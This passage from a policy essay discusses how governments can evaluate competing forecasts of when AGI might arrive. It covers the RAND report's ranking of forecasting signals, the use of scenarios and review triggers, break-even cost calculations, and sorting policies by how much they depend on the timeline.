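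An executive may answer the third question by pointing to unreleased models. These could be excellent evidence, but officials need someone independent to examine them, as METR did at Anthropic. In May 2026, European Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos model and ask for access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Seeking access is a better way to find out what AI can do than quoting a chief executive's speeches. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) invited independent experts to advise the officials who enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The panel's job is enforcement, not forecasting, but its members could question a company's evidence.

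The fourth question is probably the most useful. A witness who can't think of anything that would change their mind would presumably say the same thing whatever the facts, so their ratio is close to 1. A good answer names a result and a date, such as "If no model can reliably do a week's work by the end of 2027, I'll move my forecast back by three years." Skeptics should get the question too, and Gary Marcus's bet on ten listed tasks is a good answer.

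The answer to the fifth question shouldn't disqualify anyone, because nearly everyone who knows a lot about AI has something to gain. Officials can use it to estimate how often a person in that position would make the claim if it were false.

Neither side of the European dispute does very well on these questions:

| Question | Von der Leyen's speech | The scientists' letter |
|---|---|---|
| Which event? | AI "approaching human reasoning", with no test | The same event, also with no clear test |
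| How likely? | "We expect" it in 2026 | Low enough to call the claim inaccurate |
| What evidence? | Statements by three executives | The executives' motives and a supposed lack of data |
| What would change your mind? | Not stated | "Empirical evidence and formal proof" |
| What do you gain? | A more flexible budget | For the ICCL, support for its campaign on AI |

Officials should also keep the answers and ask again a year later. That would give them the consistent series of dates that executives' interviews don't provide.

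### RAND's ranking of signals

Sarma and colleagues wrote their RAND report mainly for American policymakers. Language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers saw no sign that the models' errors were biased in a particular direction, but readers might still want to know that these companies' products helped write advice about the companies.

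They rank the signals that governments commonly use:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power alone doesn't produce ability |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters aren't a representative group |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail for new methods |
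| Specific dates | Low | No track record |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement between disciplines |

(Scaling laws are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it.)

"Robustness" here means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. The shift toward earlier dates among many people belongs near the top of the table, and an executive's estimate of "two to three years" belongs near the bottom.

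Two of the high ratings seem generous, and "medium" would be fairer for both signals. Investment isn't independent of the companies' own bold claims. Sarma and colleagues count surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, but the people behind all three react to the same product launches and read one another's work.

### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of looking for the best date. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. A finance ministry could likewise test how its tax and pension rules would work if AI could do most office work by 2029, if it spread slowly through the 2030s, or if progress stalled. The spokesperson's remark about preparing for different scenarios is much the same advice.

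The RAND researchers also recommend asking forecasters conditional questions. A minister who is told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular law would reduce that to 10% or leave it at 20%.

Governments should also decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume AGI is far off.

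The first of these triggers may be close. METR's longest 50% time horizon is 27 hours, and two working weeks are 80 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 80 hours in about five and a half months, or around May 2027. However, this horizon reflects a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers, and few managers would accept that rate from a contractor. The second trigger is much harder to observe from outside. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but writing code is only part of research, and companies treat the best data on the rest as confidential. A government that wants to use this trigger first needs a way to get that data.

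The researchers warn against treating triggers as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that people expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. So a trigger should require a named person to hold a review, without fixing the decision in advance.

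Reviews also need to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking several indicators continuously, because an annual assessment would be too slow if AGI arrives in the late 2020s. Early in 2026, they listed the best models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of novel reasoning. By September, OpenAI was reporting a nearly perfect score on the test's successor.

### The costs of acting early and late

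People who want governments to plan for short timelines often argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, governments could face dangerous systems without safeguards and write rules in a panic. Preparing now for AGI that arrives in 2050 would only mean that they had hired technical experts sooner than they needed to.

Sarma and colleagues also present the opposing case. Poorly designed rules can favor large companies over startups, discourage research and open-source development, and block defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to ignore because they are spread out and slow to appear, and nobody can count the inventions lost when research is discouraged. If the possible disaster is bad enough, the argument from unequal harms can also justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

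A simple calculation shows when the disagreement about dates matters. If a policy costs C and would prevent a loss of L should AGI arrive soon, it is worth adopting when the probability that AGI arrives soon is above C/L. Suppose that the loss is €20 billion:

| Cost of the policy | Worth adopting above | At 20% | At 27%, after one executive | At 50%, after the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
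| €5 billion | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| €12 billion | 60% | No | No | No |

The executive's claim changes only the middle decision, so the official doesn't need to settle whether to believe the executive before making the other two. In practice nobody knows C or L very well, and putting more work into estimating them might improve policy more than a better date would.

### Sorting policies by date

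Sarma and colleagues divide policies into those that are useful on any timeline and those that make sense only on some. They also suggest matching each kind of policy to its own evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, support for research should continue regardless, and help for workers can largely follow what happens in the labor market. Applied to some examples, this gives roughly:

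| Policy | Dependence on the date | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hire people who can test AI models | Very low | Now |
| Keep more of the budget unallocated | Very low | Now |
| Fund research and train scientists | Low | Continuously |
| Test models for help with biological weapons | Low, since this danger can come before AGI | Before each release |
| Make unemployment insurance able to expand quickly | Medium | Build it now, use it when jobs disappear |
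| Triple data center capacity | Medium | In stages, as demand grows |
| Retrain people to leave an occupation | High | When its wages or employment fall |
| Impose strict rules based on AGI arriving by 2030 | High | Only if short timelines look likely |
| Do nothing about jobs until effects appear | High | Only if long timelines look likely |

Waiting, in the last row, depends on a long timeline as much as emergency rules depend on a short one, which is easy to overlook because waiting looks neutral. Unemployment systems take years of legislation and administrative work to change, so a government that starts only when people lose their jobs will help them too late.

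The best argument for policies that make sense whether AI advances quickly or slowly is that people who disagree about timelines can still agree on them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also want governments to become more resilient and better informed. These policies remain useful if progress comes from an unexpected method, and governments don't need to reverse them whenever forecasts change.

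But such policies don't cover every decision. A student who starts medical school today may not practice independently until the late 2030s, and a power station lasts for decades. The number of radiologists to train depends on when AI might be able to do their work. Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training them shows the danger of acting on one confident forecast. A health ministry could instead adjust the number of training places a little each year, which limits the damage if the forecast is wrong.

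### No time to wait for proof

People who expect AGI very soon raise a serious objection, which is that there may not be enough time for such careful preparation. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events could overtake much of what they recommend, but they see this as a reason to start immediately and put the quickest measures first.

The EU took 38 months to pass the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to adoption in June 2024. At that pace, a law proposed in January 2027 would pass in March 2030. Demis Hassabis's estimate of two to three years puts AGI between October 2028 and October 2029. If he's right, even a law proposed now would pass after AGI arrives, and waiting another year for proof would delay it further.

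Proof may also come too late to be useful, since even Anthropic admits that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration in time. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the strongest public evidence that an acceleration is under way, but it doesn't prove that AGI is near. If a government needs more time to prepare a measure than it can expect to have after a warning, it has to start before the warning comes.

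Governments can begin without restricting AI, though. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which Amodei signed according to Fortune (2026), called for the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Building those tools costs much less than slowing development now, and it gives the government a choice it would otherwise lack. A government can also draft emergency legislation without passing it, or negotiate access to unreleased models under powers it already has. These steps take months instead of years.

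The objection that there is no time to wait for proof is weaker when people use it to support drastic measures, because it applies equally to any near date. Ilya Sutskever's email of July 2017 implied AGI by about 2023 to 2025, and a government that saw it could have decided that it had no time to wait then, too. An expiry date on such measures would limit the harm from that kind of mistake. An emergency law passed in 2017 with a three-year limit would have lapsed in 2020 unless legislators voted to renew it, and by then they could have seen how little office work AI could do.
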